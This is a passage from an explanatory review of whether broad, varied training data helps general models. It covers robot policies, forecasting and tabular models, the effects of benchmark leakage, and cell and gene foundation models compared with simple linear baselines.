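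Some of the other tests are harder to explain by copying. The training data contained many recordings of robots putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another, and the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when they had only collected data of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 followed both instructions much better than the earlier models, although it needed the subgoal pictures for the second. A model that imitated the most similar recording, as Kang and colleagues' video generators often did, would have put everything in the usual place.

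Across all the experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Removing the most varied data

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of broad training data, because π0.7 also differs from the older models in design and labelling. Two further experiments by Ai and colleagues come closer.

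In one experiment, they ranked their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without the labels. With the labels, the models kept improving as the collection grew, even though its average quality fell. Without them, adding the worse recordings could lower performance. This may help explain why varied robot data has sometimes hurt performance, as it did with OpenVLA. However, the larger collections differed from the smaller ones in both quantity and quality, and all of them covered the same kind of task.

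The other experiment tests breadth more directly. The researchers removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. For comparison, they trained another model with a random 20% removed, so the two models had the same amount of data. On short tasks for which the team had collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker, the model without the most varied data did much worse than both the other model and the original.

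The amount of data can't explain that gap. But the most varied fifth may also have contained the recordings most like the test tasks, so the benefit could have come partly from coverage. To separate the effects of variety and coverage, the researchers would first have to remove the recordings closest to each test task from both collections, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches. All these models also used the labels, so the experiment does not show whether variety would help as much without them.

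### RoboCasa365: new tasks without a coach

Results from a public test in simulated kitchens are much less encouraging. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) built 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens. They trained four models on 300 of the tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each task. The table shows success rates in per cent, from 30 attempts at each test task.

| Test tasks | Diffusion Policy | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
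|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills, in training | 15.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Several steps, in training | 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Several steps, not in training | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

After training on 300 tasks, even the best model succeeded unaided in only about 21 of 480 attempts at 16 unseen multi-step tasks.

The best model also failed on 90% of attempts at multi-step tasks it had trained on, so poor generalisation is not the only problem. Some of these tasks have many steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. These figures are not directly comparable with π0.7's, which come from real robots and from new tasks that were either short or done with a coach. Both sets of results are consistent with models that can carry out many single steps in new circumstances but can't reliably complete a long sequence of them.

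Broad training was more useful as preparation for further training. Nasiriany and colleagues gave GR00T N1.5, a publicly available robot model, different kinds of training in the simulator and then fine-tuned it on the unseen multi-step tasks. The table shows its success rates in per cent with 50 and 500 demonstrations of each new task.

| Earlier training in the simulator | 50 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
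|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 33.3 |
| 50 tasks | 23.8 | 38.5 |
| 300 tasks | 32.3 | 44.0 |
| 300 tasks, plus machine-made demonstrations of 60 | 22.7 | 42.1 |

Training on 300 tasks instead of 50 helped most when there were few demonstrations of the new task. But the 300-task collection also had six times as many demonstrations, so some of the gain may have come from having more data.

The last row suggests that the results depended on more than the quantity of data. The machine-made demonstrations added about four times as many hours as the human ones, but they made the results worse. Nasiriany and colleagues blame the uneven quality of the machine-made demonstrations. These demonstrations also covered only single skills, which probably left the model with much less training on longer tasks.

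Training on many tasks did not protect the models against small physical changes. The fully trained model succeeded on 42.1% of attempts at the new multi-step tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered this only to 39.2%, but moving the cameras lowered it to 31.5%, and shifting the robot's starting position lowered it to 30.2%. Liao and colleagues describe the same pattern in other robot tests, where policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background.

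### Scenes, skills and robots

If breadth helps in some ways and not in others, a team with a limited budget needs to know what to vary. Shi and colleagues took three 10% samples of the AgiBot World data. The first came from a random tenth of the settings, such as particular kitchen counters, so it had few scenes. The second came from the tenth of the tasks that best matched the test, so it had many scenes but fewer skills. The third took a tenth of the recordings from every task. They trained a model on each sample, fine-tuned all three on the same demonstrations of the test tasks, and ran 120 trials with each on a real robot.

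On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.33 with few scenes, 0.36 with matching tasks and 0.46 with the broad sample. A model with no earlier robot training of this kind scored 0.28. The broad sample gave the highest score even though only 59% of its recordings involved the skills in the test, compared with 71% of the recordings from matching tasks. In unfamiliar settings, training on few scenes lowered the score more (by 0.13 points) than training on few skills (by 0.08 to 0.09).

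This differs from the Apple speech experiments, where training on selected, relevant audio beat training on a broad sample. One possible reason is that the speech researchers picked individual clips, whereas Shi and colleagues picked whole tasks by the skills they involved.

Other studies also find a large benefit from varied scenes. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a robot's score for pouring water rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in 16. With 16 environments, using four objects in each instead of one made no difference. The paper also reports that DROID's developers found that a version of their dataset with fewer scenes but the same size gave worse results in unfamiliar conditions.

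RoboCasa365 suggests that the benefit of training in more kitchens levels off. Without fine-tuning, models trained on single skills in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens succeeded 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of the time in new kitchens. Going from 5 to 25 kitchens added 10 percentage points, while going from 25 to 2,500 added about 5.

The evidence on training with many robots is mixed. *HubEgo-100K* cites RT-2-X, a model whose success rate on a set of new skills rose from 27.3% to 75.8% when its developers added data from other robots. But Shi and colleagues found that a model can adapt to a new robot after training on only one. They compared two versions of the same model, one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 kinds of robot, and the other on AgiBot World, which covers one. They fine-tuned both for a simulated arm that appears in Open X-Embodiment but not in AgiBot World.

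With 125 demonstrations per task, the version trained on many robots did slightly better than the single-robot version. The two were level at 250, and beyond that the single-robot version led. On a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task, the single-robot version scored 0.43 on average and the many-robot version scored 0.38. Data from many robots could still be useful, since the two collections differ in quality and in much else. The experiment shows only that a team with consistent data from one robot can do without data from many, provided they can collect some demonstrations on the new machine. π0.7 had no such demonstrations when it folded shirts with the UR5e arms.

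The best kind of data also depends on how the new robot differs from the old ones. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, fine-tuned π0.5 on several collections of the same size. When the camera angle or the robot's appearance changed, a wide range of angles and appearances worked best, even better than data chosen to resemble the new set-up. When the shape of the arm or gripper changed, random variety helped much less. Pairs of recordings in which two different robots did the same task in the same scene along similar paths helped most.

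Such pairs presumably make it easier to learn how one robot's movements correspond to the other's. On real robots, training on data that included them raised success by an average of 22.5% over training on large collections of unpaired data.

### Different people, different speeds

Differences between robot operators can make training harder. If two operators move a hand along the same path at different speeds, one hand reaches the end of the path in the next second while the other gets only halfway. The training data then pairs what looks like the same situation with two different movements.

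Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed for each situation. They cut each recorded movement at the point where its total motion best matched that prediction, then stretched or compressed it to a standard number of steps. This kept the different routes people had taken but removed most of the differences in pace. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as it had risen when they used 2.5 times as much pretraining data. π0.7's speed label addresses a similar problem by giving the model the duration of the whole attempt.

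Shi and colleagues removed one effect of having many operators but did not vary their number, so their result does not show that a team should hire fewer operators. *EgoVerse* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the number of people, using video of humans folding clothes and placing a cup on a saucer. With the amount of video fixed, training on more people improved predictions for people the model had not seen. However, the researchers measured the error in predicted movements, and a lower error does not guarantee that a robot will fold more clothes.

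### Practising many tasks at once

Further training can also weaken abilities a broad model already has. When Nasiriany and colleagues taught their model 20 multi-step tasks after it had learned single skills, its success rate on the single skills fell from 41.5% to 13.9%. Reinforcement learning on one task carries the same risk. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) asked whether practising many tasks together prevents this loss.

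The researchers started from π0.5 and had it pick up objects in simulated homes. It initially succeeded about 30% of the time. Each task paired one object with one scene, and the number of tasks ranged from 1 to 144. The robot made 20 attempts at each task in each of ten rounds, and they compared three ways of learning from these attempts.

The simplest was to train the model further on its own successes. The other two used a critic, a separate network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. In one of these, the model stayed unchanged and proposed 32 actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest value of

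Q(s, aᵢ, c)

where s is the situation, aᵢ is the proposed action, c is the task and Q is the critic's estimate. In the other, the researchers trained the model itself to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

After practice on a single task, all three methods made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more tasks, both methods that used a critic began to improve performance on tasks the robot had never practised, while training on successes alone helped much less. The methods with a critic gained up to 58 percentage points over the original model for familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 points for new objects.

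The run with 144 tasks also included 144 times as many attempts as the run with one, so these figures combine the effects of variety and quantity. A separate comparison provides better evidence about variety. Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes hardly improved performance on other objects, whereas practising with more objects, each in a single scene, improved performance on both new objects and new scenes. A new object often requires a different grip, while a new scene mostly changes the camera image.

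The improvement depended on how closely the practised objects resembled the new ones. Success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. With wine bottles, retraining the model with the critic's help left its success rate far below the original, even after 144 tasks. Leaving the model unchanged and using the critic to choose among its proposals instead raised success from 24% to 44%. Most of that gain came when the 144-task training set added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

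The tasks in LIBERO, another simulated test, differ from one another much more. Practising more of them reduced the drop in performance on unpractised tasks but did not turn it into a gain.

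## Forecasts and tables: general models of numerical data

Robot recordings are hard to combine because the same motion appears as different numbers on different machines. Measurements from different fields have even less in common. The word "river" means roughly the same thing on every web page, but the number 40 could be a car's speed, a day's sales or a river's flow in cubic metres per second. Measurements also arrive at different intervals, such as every few minutes for traffic sensors and once a year for some economic statistics.

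Forecasters have therefore usually fitted a new model to each system. Rescaling every series to a common range removes the units, but it doesn't provide information about what the numbers measure or how one affects another. A general model needs another source for that information.

### UNICON: learning a system from examples

UNICON, which Wu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gets this information from the examples in its input. The model treats every system as a network of places or things, such as road sensors, river basins or web pages, each with one or more measurements. In one traffic test, each example pairs an hour of readings from 307 sensors with the readings at a set time up to an hour later.

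UNICON has 41.6 million parameters, about a third as many as the smallest GPT-2. Wu and colleagues trained it on 20 data sources: eight on weather, land, soil and oceans; four on rivers; and two each on traffic, electricity, sunlight and city travel. They then froze its weights and tested it on nine systems.

| Relation to the training data | Test systems |
|---|---|
| Training source, unseen period | Californian traffic (PEMS04), US rivers (CAMELS-US) |
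| New dataset, familiar discipline | Traffic in Los Angeles and elsewhere in California, rivers in Chile and Central Europe |
| Discipline absent from training | Air pollution, views of Wikipedia's mathematics pages, magnetic disturbances during the solar storm of May 2024 |

The researchers compared UNICON with a leading specialist model for each system and with a simple nearest-neighbour method. The simple method used the same five examples as UNICON and averaged their outcomes, giving more weight to the closest matches. UNICON beat it on all nine systems and came close to the specialist models on many. On the Wikipedia pages it matched the specialist model, although it had not trained on any web traffic.

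Results for two systems are more mixed. On Central European rivers, the specialist was more accurate one day ahead and when the water was high, which makes it the better choice for flood warnings. UNICON did better at lower flows and at intermediate horizons. On the Wikipedia pages, UNICON was more accurate at the longest horizons, up to 14 days, but it predicted the target day directly, whereas the specialist had to forecast one day at a time and feed its own predictions back in.

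Wu and colleagues chose examples by searching each system's earlier records for the stretches that most resembled the current one. Randomly chosen examples also helped, but similar ones worked best. In the three new disciplines, one similar example gave most of the benefit of five, but a single example can hold a lot of information. For the Wikipedia pages, it contains eight days of views for 1,068 pages, or 8,544 numbers, plus the outcome for each page.

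The researchers also had language-model agents design a procedure for each system that used UNICON's forecasts. The one for Wikipedia was roughly

ŷ = ŷ₀ + a × [0.41(ŷ₁ − ŷ₀) + 0.31(ŷ₂ − ŷ₀) + 0.41(ŷ₃ − ŷ₀)]

Here ŷ₀ is the ordinary forecast. The other three forecasts use examples from the same day of the week, examples of a similar scale, and a larger set of similar examples. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much those three forecasts disagree. If the ordinary forecast is 100, the others are 110, 105 and 108, and a is 0.5, the final forecast is about 104.5.

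With these procedures, UNICON beat the specialists on the Wikipedia pages and on Chilean rivers. The river procedure moved each basin's forecast towards its current flow, using a separate weight for each basin. UNICON's weights stayed the same, but part of the system was tuned to the target, so the winner is better described as a specialist built on a broad model.

### What more sources gained and cost

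Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of breadth in numerical data. They trained models on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 sources, keeping model size and computing budget the same. The gains on unfamiliar systems extended to the three new disciplines, and the 20-source model did best overall.

Broad training only slightly reduced performance on the original sources. On Californian traffic and US rivers, the 20-source model did nearly as well as models trained on each system alone with the entire budget. A single-source model trained with only a twentieth of the budget, about the share each source got in the 20-source model, did much worse. Training on the other 19 sources had apparently made up for most of the reduction in training on each source.

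That comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers measured the single-source model partway through a longer run, but the 20-source model at the end of its run. Models often improve late in training, as the program makes smaller adjustments to the weights, so a single-source run planned from the start to use a twentieth of the budget might have done better than the unfinished one.

It is also unclear which kind of breadth helped. The larger collections covered more disciplines, but they were also more likely to include something relevant to each test. For example, air pollution depends on the weather, and views of mathematics pages presumably follow the working week, as traffic and subway journeys do. Wu and colleagues trained two ten-source models, one with more sources from five disciplines and the other with a wider range of disciplines. But their direct comparison used traffic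 and river systems that were in both mixtures, so it tests whether the wider range worsens forecasts for familiar systems, not whether it improves them for new ones.

Wu and colleagues point out that they tested particular collections under one fixed budget, so their results don't establish a general law relating performance to data, model size and computing power. They also tested only forecasting and left open how best to choose the examples.

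### Tuned models trained from scratch

A general model can seem good because it is compared only with weak models. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested this in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting. They noticed that developers of new foundation models often compared them only with other foundation models, so they built strong narrow models for the same tasks, each trained only on its own task's data.

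For DNA and satellite images, the researchers started from standard convolutional networks, which scan the input with small filters. A program chose the width of the filters in each layer and the spacing between the input positions each filter covers. It then tuned the training settings and trained the network from scratch.

For forecasting, they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old:

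ŷₜ = c + a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + … + aₚyₜ₋ₚ

Each forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p readings. Standard software usually considers no more than about five past readings, which is too few to show a daily cycle in hourly data. Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, or about three weeks of hourly data, so their model had at most 513 parameters.

The table compares these models with the foundation model that had the best average in each field.

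| Field | Measure | Best foundation model | Tuned model from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (18 tasks) | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images (9 tasks) | Average score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Forecasting (28 tasks) | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The narrow models outperformed the foundation models in genomics and came close to them in satellite imaging and forecasting. They stayed competitive with only a fifth of the task data, where pretraining ought to help most. In that test, one foundation model beat them in satellite imaging, one in forecasting and two in genomics.

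These results are strong evidence against the idea that pretraining automatically beats careful work on a single task. They are weaker evidence about breadth across fields, because most of these foundation models were confined to one field, such as DNA. Within genomics, variety seemed to help. A 500-million-parameter model trained on the DNA of many species averaged 0.700, while a model of the same size trained on human genomes averaged 0.625, even though the human collection contained over a hundred times as many DNA letters. In satellite imaging, larger versions of the foundation models consistently did better than smaller ones, so they did benefit from pretraining.

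The linear model also had an advantage over some of the other models in the forecasting comparison, because it trained on each task's data while models such as Google's first TimesFM forecast zero-shot. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the linear model could learn only from the 512 past readings that the zero-shot models also received. It still performed about as well as the openly available models at short horizons.

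### Where newer forecasting models stand

General forecasting models have improved since then. Amazon released Chronos-2 in October 2025, and Google announced TimesFM-3 in August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that Google's model has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and artificial readings. It can use several related series at once, along with events known in advance, such as a shop's planned promotions.

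In Google's tests, TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on the public benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. It matched or beat the others even when it used the history of only one series at a time.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that developers can tune models to public tests that never change. They altered real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench by strengthening one feature at a time, such as a trend or a seasonal pattern. On the altered series, TimesFM-3 was the most accurate of seven foundation models for at least five of the eight features in every set of tests. Its lead on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't seem to depend on access to the exact test series.

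They also checked whether each forecast changed by the right amount when the series did:

score = √[Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ(Δy)²]

Δy is the change in the true outcome and Δŷ is the change in the forecast. If strengthening a trend raises the outcome by 10 and the forecast by 6, the score is 0.4. A model scores 1 if its forecast doesn't change, and more than 1 if its forecast moves in the wrong direction. The score helps distinguish a model that has detected a pattern from one whose forecasts happen to be close on average.

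Users can't tell from either comparison whether to replace a well-tuned narrow model, because Google compared only pretrained models and Zhang and colleagues added only very simple statistical methods. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) is more useful for electricity. It compares forecasts of the carbon emissions per unit of electricity over the next 96 hours in nine parts of Norway and Sweden. The narrow models were SARIMA, a statistical method that handles seasonal cycles, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The general models were Chronos-2 and two versions of Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026.

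On data from 2025, all three general models beat both narrow methods, with average percentage errors 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower. Each general model also beat SARIMA in all nine areas. The smaller Timestral has only five million parameters, so a general model did not need to be large to beat the narrow methods.

However, the narrow models were far from the best possible. Nicolaysen kept their existing settings, and their training data for this test ended in December 2023. SARIMA forecast from the latest 45 days of data, while the general models could use the latest 8,192 hours (341 days). Xu and colleagues had found that a longer history was critical for their linear model, so some of the general models' advantage may come from their longer input.

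*Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) compares Chronos-Bolt, a predecessor of Chronos-2, with FLAIR, a method that fits each series from its own history. On an older benchmark of 25 datasets, FLAIR had the lower relative error on one measure (0.678 against 0.791) and Chronos-Bolt had the lower relative error on the other (0.624 against 0.716).

### How much leakage matters

General forecasting models and their benchmarks often draw on the same public archives. *Don't Learn the Shape* leaves out two models on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, the first TimesFM and Lag-Llama, because test data had leaked into their training, according to their own leaderboard entries. *TS-ICL* (2026) excludes Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 from its main comparison on fev-bench, with which they have a reported overlap of 28% and 10% respectively.

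An overlap figure doesn't show how much the leak improved the score. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured this with daily rainfall records. The training data for the original Chronos included some American rain gauges but not others in the same network. The researchers checked 299 stretches of rainfall value by value against the training files, then compared Chronos's performance on them with that on gauges outside its training data, over the same years.

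Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, because their rainfall was harder to predict. Five other models, whose listed training data included none of these gauges, also did worse on them. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from having trained on a gauge was at most about 5% to 6% of Chronos's prediction loss.

The effect was probably small because Chronos had rarely been trained on the same data twice. The researchers estimated that each day of rainfall appeared unmixed with other data about once in training, and that the exact 576-day stretches used in the test almost never appeared whole. When they trained models further on repeated copies, most began to memorise after 8 to 80 exposures. The two TimesFM models they tested also learned from near-copies and from blends of a test series with other series.

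Leakage may well matter more elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Moirai did better on most affected datasets when its training data included earlier parts of the same series. In another, adding related series from the same period to a small model's training changed its error by about 12% on average.

Testing on data recorded after a model's release prevents direct copying but brings other problems. In Yang and colleagues' data, recent rainfall was easier to predict than older rainfall for reasons unrelated to leakage. Nicolaysen tested the electricity models on 14 forecast dates after Timestral's release, and their average errors were again lower than the narrow models', by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. But with so few dates, the test could reliably detect only differences of about three points or more, so Nicolaysen reported the result as undetermined.

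Live tests can collect much more of this evidence. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that requires forecasts of 186 energy series before the outcomes exist. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, do the same for 17 datasets from 11 domains, including river flow, bicycle hire and earthquakes. They found that general models forecast these datasets well without training on them, but that the models' ranking differed greatly from the rankings on fixed benchmarks. The general ability therefore looks real, but a leaderboard is a poor guide to which model forecasts best.

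### TabPFN: breadth from invented tables

Developers can also avoid leakage by inventing the training data. TabPFN, a model for predicting one column of a table from the others, learned from artificial tables. A hospital might give it a table of past patients, with their ages, test results and diagnoses, and ask for the diagnoses of new patients. Boosted trees, long the standard method for this kind of problem, have to be fitted to each new table. TabPFN instead learns each new table in context, using the labelled rows as examples.

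To create training data, a program invents a random set of relations between columns, such as one column causing changes in two others. It generates rows that follow those relations, hides some of the answers and trains the model to predict them. Then it invents another table. A model that did this perfectly would follow the rule

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D)

D is the labelled rows, x is the new row, y is its missing answer, and φ is one of the processes that might have produced the table. The model weights each process's prediction by how probable that process is, given the labelled rows. Suppose only two processes are possible, and they are equally likely beforehand. One gives a new patient a 90% chance of having a disease, the other gives 30%, and the labelled rows are four times as likely under the first process. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction is 0.8 ×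 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%.

This is the same averaging that Raventós and colleagues' transformers did when they had memorised a few tasks, but TabPFN's generator hardly ever repeats a task, so memorising particular tables is of no use. The breadth comes from the range of processes that the developers thought to include. If real tables follow relations that the generator rarely or never produces, the model will have learned little that applies to them, and generating more tables the same way won't help.

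TabPFN does well against boosted trees, especially on smaller tables. Rezaee reports that the original version beat them on small datasets and matched automated systems that test and combine many methods, while running 230 times as fast. In November 2025, TabPFN's developers reported that version 2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on every classification dataset they tried with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and on 87% of larger ones. Both programs used default settings, and tuning XGBoost for each table would have made the test harder.

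TabPFN and similar models do less well when the new rows come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Rezaee cites an evaluation on 142 datasets, some with test rows from later periods or new groups, such as different customers. General table models were strongest on small and medium-sized tables whose test rows came from the same distribution as the labelled rows. On the other tables, boosted trees and neural networks trained for the task were competitive or better.

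Broad training on text has been less successful for tables. Language models can do well when only a handful of labelled rows exist, because their training on text helps them interpret the columns, but boosted trees overtake them as the number of rows grows. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, initially appeared to beat both XGBoost and TabPFN. Other researchers later found test data in its training set. They also found that its parent model reached 92% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy after ordinary instruction tuning, with no training on tables.

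Artificial data is now used in forecasting too. Nicolaysen notes that Chronos-2 learned to handle single series from real data, but learned to use several related series together entirely from artificial data. So for tables and forecasts, variety in the underlying relations can be useful even when none of the numbers describe anything real.

### Does a general model still need built-in structure?

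Rezaee, reviewing nine kinds of data, argues that broad training on language has not removed the need for specialised designs, which build in facts about the data. For example, the order in which a network's points are listed has no bearing on how they are connected, and a graph neural network gives the same answer whatever the order. A language model reads the list from beginning to end, so it has to learn to ignore the order. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, changing only how a text described a network changed a language model's accuracy by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

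The argument depends on more than accuracy. A language model can explain a rule correctly and still break it in its own calculations. It can also match a specialist's score because it has seen the test or has extra information, such as written descriptions, that the specialist did not receive. Rezaee finds that most comparisons can't rule out these explanations. Of the 12 comparisons the review relies on most, only four reported or controlled the computing power used.

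Forecasting provides the most direct test. Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built around pretrained language models (Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF) and removed the language model or replaced it with something simpler. Across 13 datasets, the reduced systems were more accurate in most comparisons, and some took up to a thousand times less time to train and produce forecasts. Replacing the language model's pretrained weights with random ones did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the past readings hardly changed the forecasts, although order is essential to a time series.

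This is strong evidence that what those three systems had learned from text did not help their forecasts. It is not evidence against broad numerical training, since Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and UNICON forecast without a pretrained language model. Rezaee's conclusion also concerns only language models, and the review treats TabPFN as a counterexample to any simple rule that specialised designs win. TabPFN's useful assumptions come mainly from its invented training tables.

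The best reply to the removal test is that it may have been too small. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares training forecasting systems built on language models on one dataset at a time with training them on many together, and reports that those trained on many performed strongly across a wide range of situations. It also repeats the removal test, comparing versions of each system with pretrained weights, with random weights, and with no language model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a larger re-evaluation that found a benefit from the language model and attributed earlier failures to find one to the limited scale of the tests.

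The survey adds that removing a language model while also changing how the system prepares its data means testing a different system. That is a fair objection to some removal tests, but it applies less to the version with random weights, which keeps the same design. The claim about scale is harder to dismiss. If it is right, knowledge from text helps forecasting only once a system has also trained on a wide range of numerical data.

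Results in chemistry give some support to the idea that scale can replace built-in structure. MoLFormer, trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, beat graph neural networks on several tasks, while smaller models of the same kind failed to keep track of rings and branches. But the training data was all of one kind, so the result could be due to its quantity rather than its breadth.

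Rezaee proposes measuring the gap directly as models grow:

Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

L is each model's error at size N. A general model's error can keep falling while the gap between it and a specialised model stays the same, because the specialised model may be improving just as fast. Rezaee found no study that had scaled up both a language model and a suitably designed specialised model and measured the gap between them.

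Broad training data and built-in structure can also work together. UNICON trained on 20 very different sources, and its design includes the network of connections between sensors, rivers or pages. Wu and colleagues varied the sources but kept that design fixed, so their experiment can't show how much of the success on new disciplines depended on the design. Repeating the experiment without the connections, at each number of sources, would show whether broader data makes them less necessary.

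## Biology: models of DNA, proteins and cells

DNA is a string made from four chemical letters. A model of DNA predicts missing letters, or what a stretch of DNA does inside a cell. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein model can predict the chain's folded shape or whether a mutation will damage it. Data on cells comes mostly from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in one cell. The counts show how active each gene is, and a model might predict how they change when a researcher switches one gene off.

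All three kinds of data come in huge public collections, and many developers have copied the methods of language models. So far, broad training has helped less in biology than it did with speech or pictures, especially in models of cells.

### Fill-in-the-blank training for cells

Geneformer and scGPT are two well-known broad models of cells. Drug Target Review reports training sets of about 30 million cells for Geneformer and more than 33 million for scGPT. Geneformer ranks a cell's genes by how active they are relative to their usual levels, and learns to predict genes hidden from the list. scGPT instead uses rough activity levels and learns to predict hidden ones. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that a ranked list plays down absolute amounts and silent genes, both of which can matter biologically.

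The developers hope that a model that can fill in these blanks has learned how genes affect one another. If so, it should predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

### Foundation models against simple arithmetic

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep-learning models. One test used leukaemia cells in which scientists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models further on all the single changes and half the pairs, then tested how well they predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. They did this with five random splits of the pairs.

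The main baseline just adds the two separate effects:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y₀ is a gene's activity in untreated cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its activity after changing gene A or gene B alone. If these are 5, 6 and 7.5, the predicted activity after changing both genes is 8.5. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum, which does not use the data on pairs.

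The sum can't predict interactions, where two changes together have a different effect from their separate effects added up. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among a possible 124,000. None of the deep models detected them better than a rule that always predicts the untreated levels, although this was where a deep model could have improved on the sum.

Another test used changes to genes that had not been changed in the training data. The researchers compared the deep models with the average over all training experiments, and with a linear model:

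Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the activity of each measured gene after each change. G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, P does the same for each changed gene, W connects G and P, and b is the average. None of the deep models consistently beat either the linear model or the average.

The researchers also used the linear model to test what the foundation models had learned in pretraining. They used the descriptions of genes from scGPT and scFoundation as G. The resulting model beat the average, but did not consistently beat the linear model that worked out G from the training experiments alone. When they instead took P from gene-changing experiments on a different type of cell, the linear model consistently beat everything else. Pretraining on tens of millions of undisturbed cells therefore helped little with this task, and less than one closely related set of experiments did.

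The comparison covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells. Geneformer's developers had excluded such cells from its training data because they carry many mutations. Geneformer and two of the other models were also not designed for the task. But other studies have reported similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other models on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also describes a simple baseline that beat the best deep models.

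### Larger and more varied collections of cells

Poor results against a baseline could mean that the training collections were still too small or too uniform. DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026). They pretrained 400 models on collections of differing size and diversity, drawn from 22.2 million cells, and ran 6,400 experiments, some zero-shot and some after fine-tuning. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the data that developers now use, and the researchers did not find the clear relation between data and performance seen in language models.

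Geneformer's developers are more optimistic. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that performance improved as a power law with the number of parameters, and that they had earlier found consistent gains from a larger and more diverse collection of cells. They have since expanded their collection to about 104 million cells.

Both findings may be right if they concern different measures. *Assessing Scale and Predictive Diversity in Models for Single-Cell Transcriptomics* describes versions of Geneformer trained on different amounts of data. More data made them better at filling in hidden genes but did not consistently improve performance on biological tasks, and small models often matched or outperformed large ones.

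A test can also be too easy to reveal an improvement. Several cell models now identify cell types with more than 85% to 95% accuracy, and *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* argues that scores this close to the maximum don't show which models are better. That could explain a plateau in sorting cells by type, but not the poor results on gene changes, where every method has plenty of room for improvement.

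### Disputes over scoring, and newer models

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that a model can score well on common measures by predicting the average response every time, because most genes hardly respond to most changes. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes scores that give more weight to the genes that do respond, and a training method that penalises a model for making the same prediction repeatedly.

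*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models and three simple baselines. When tested on blood donors unlike those in the training data, all nine methods had a correlation above 0.9 with the true response. Yet the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that really did was only about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

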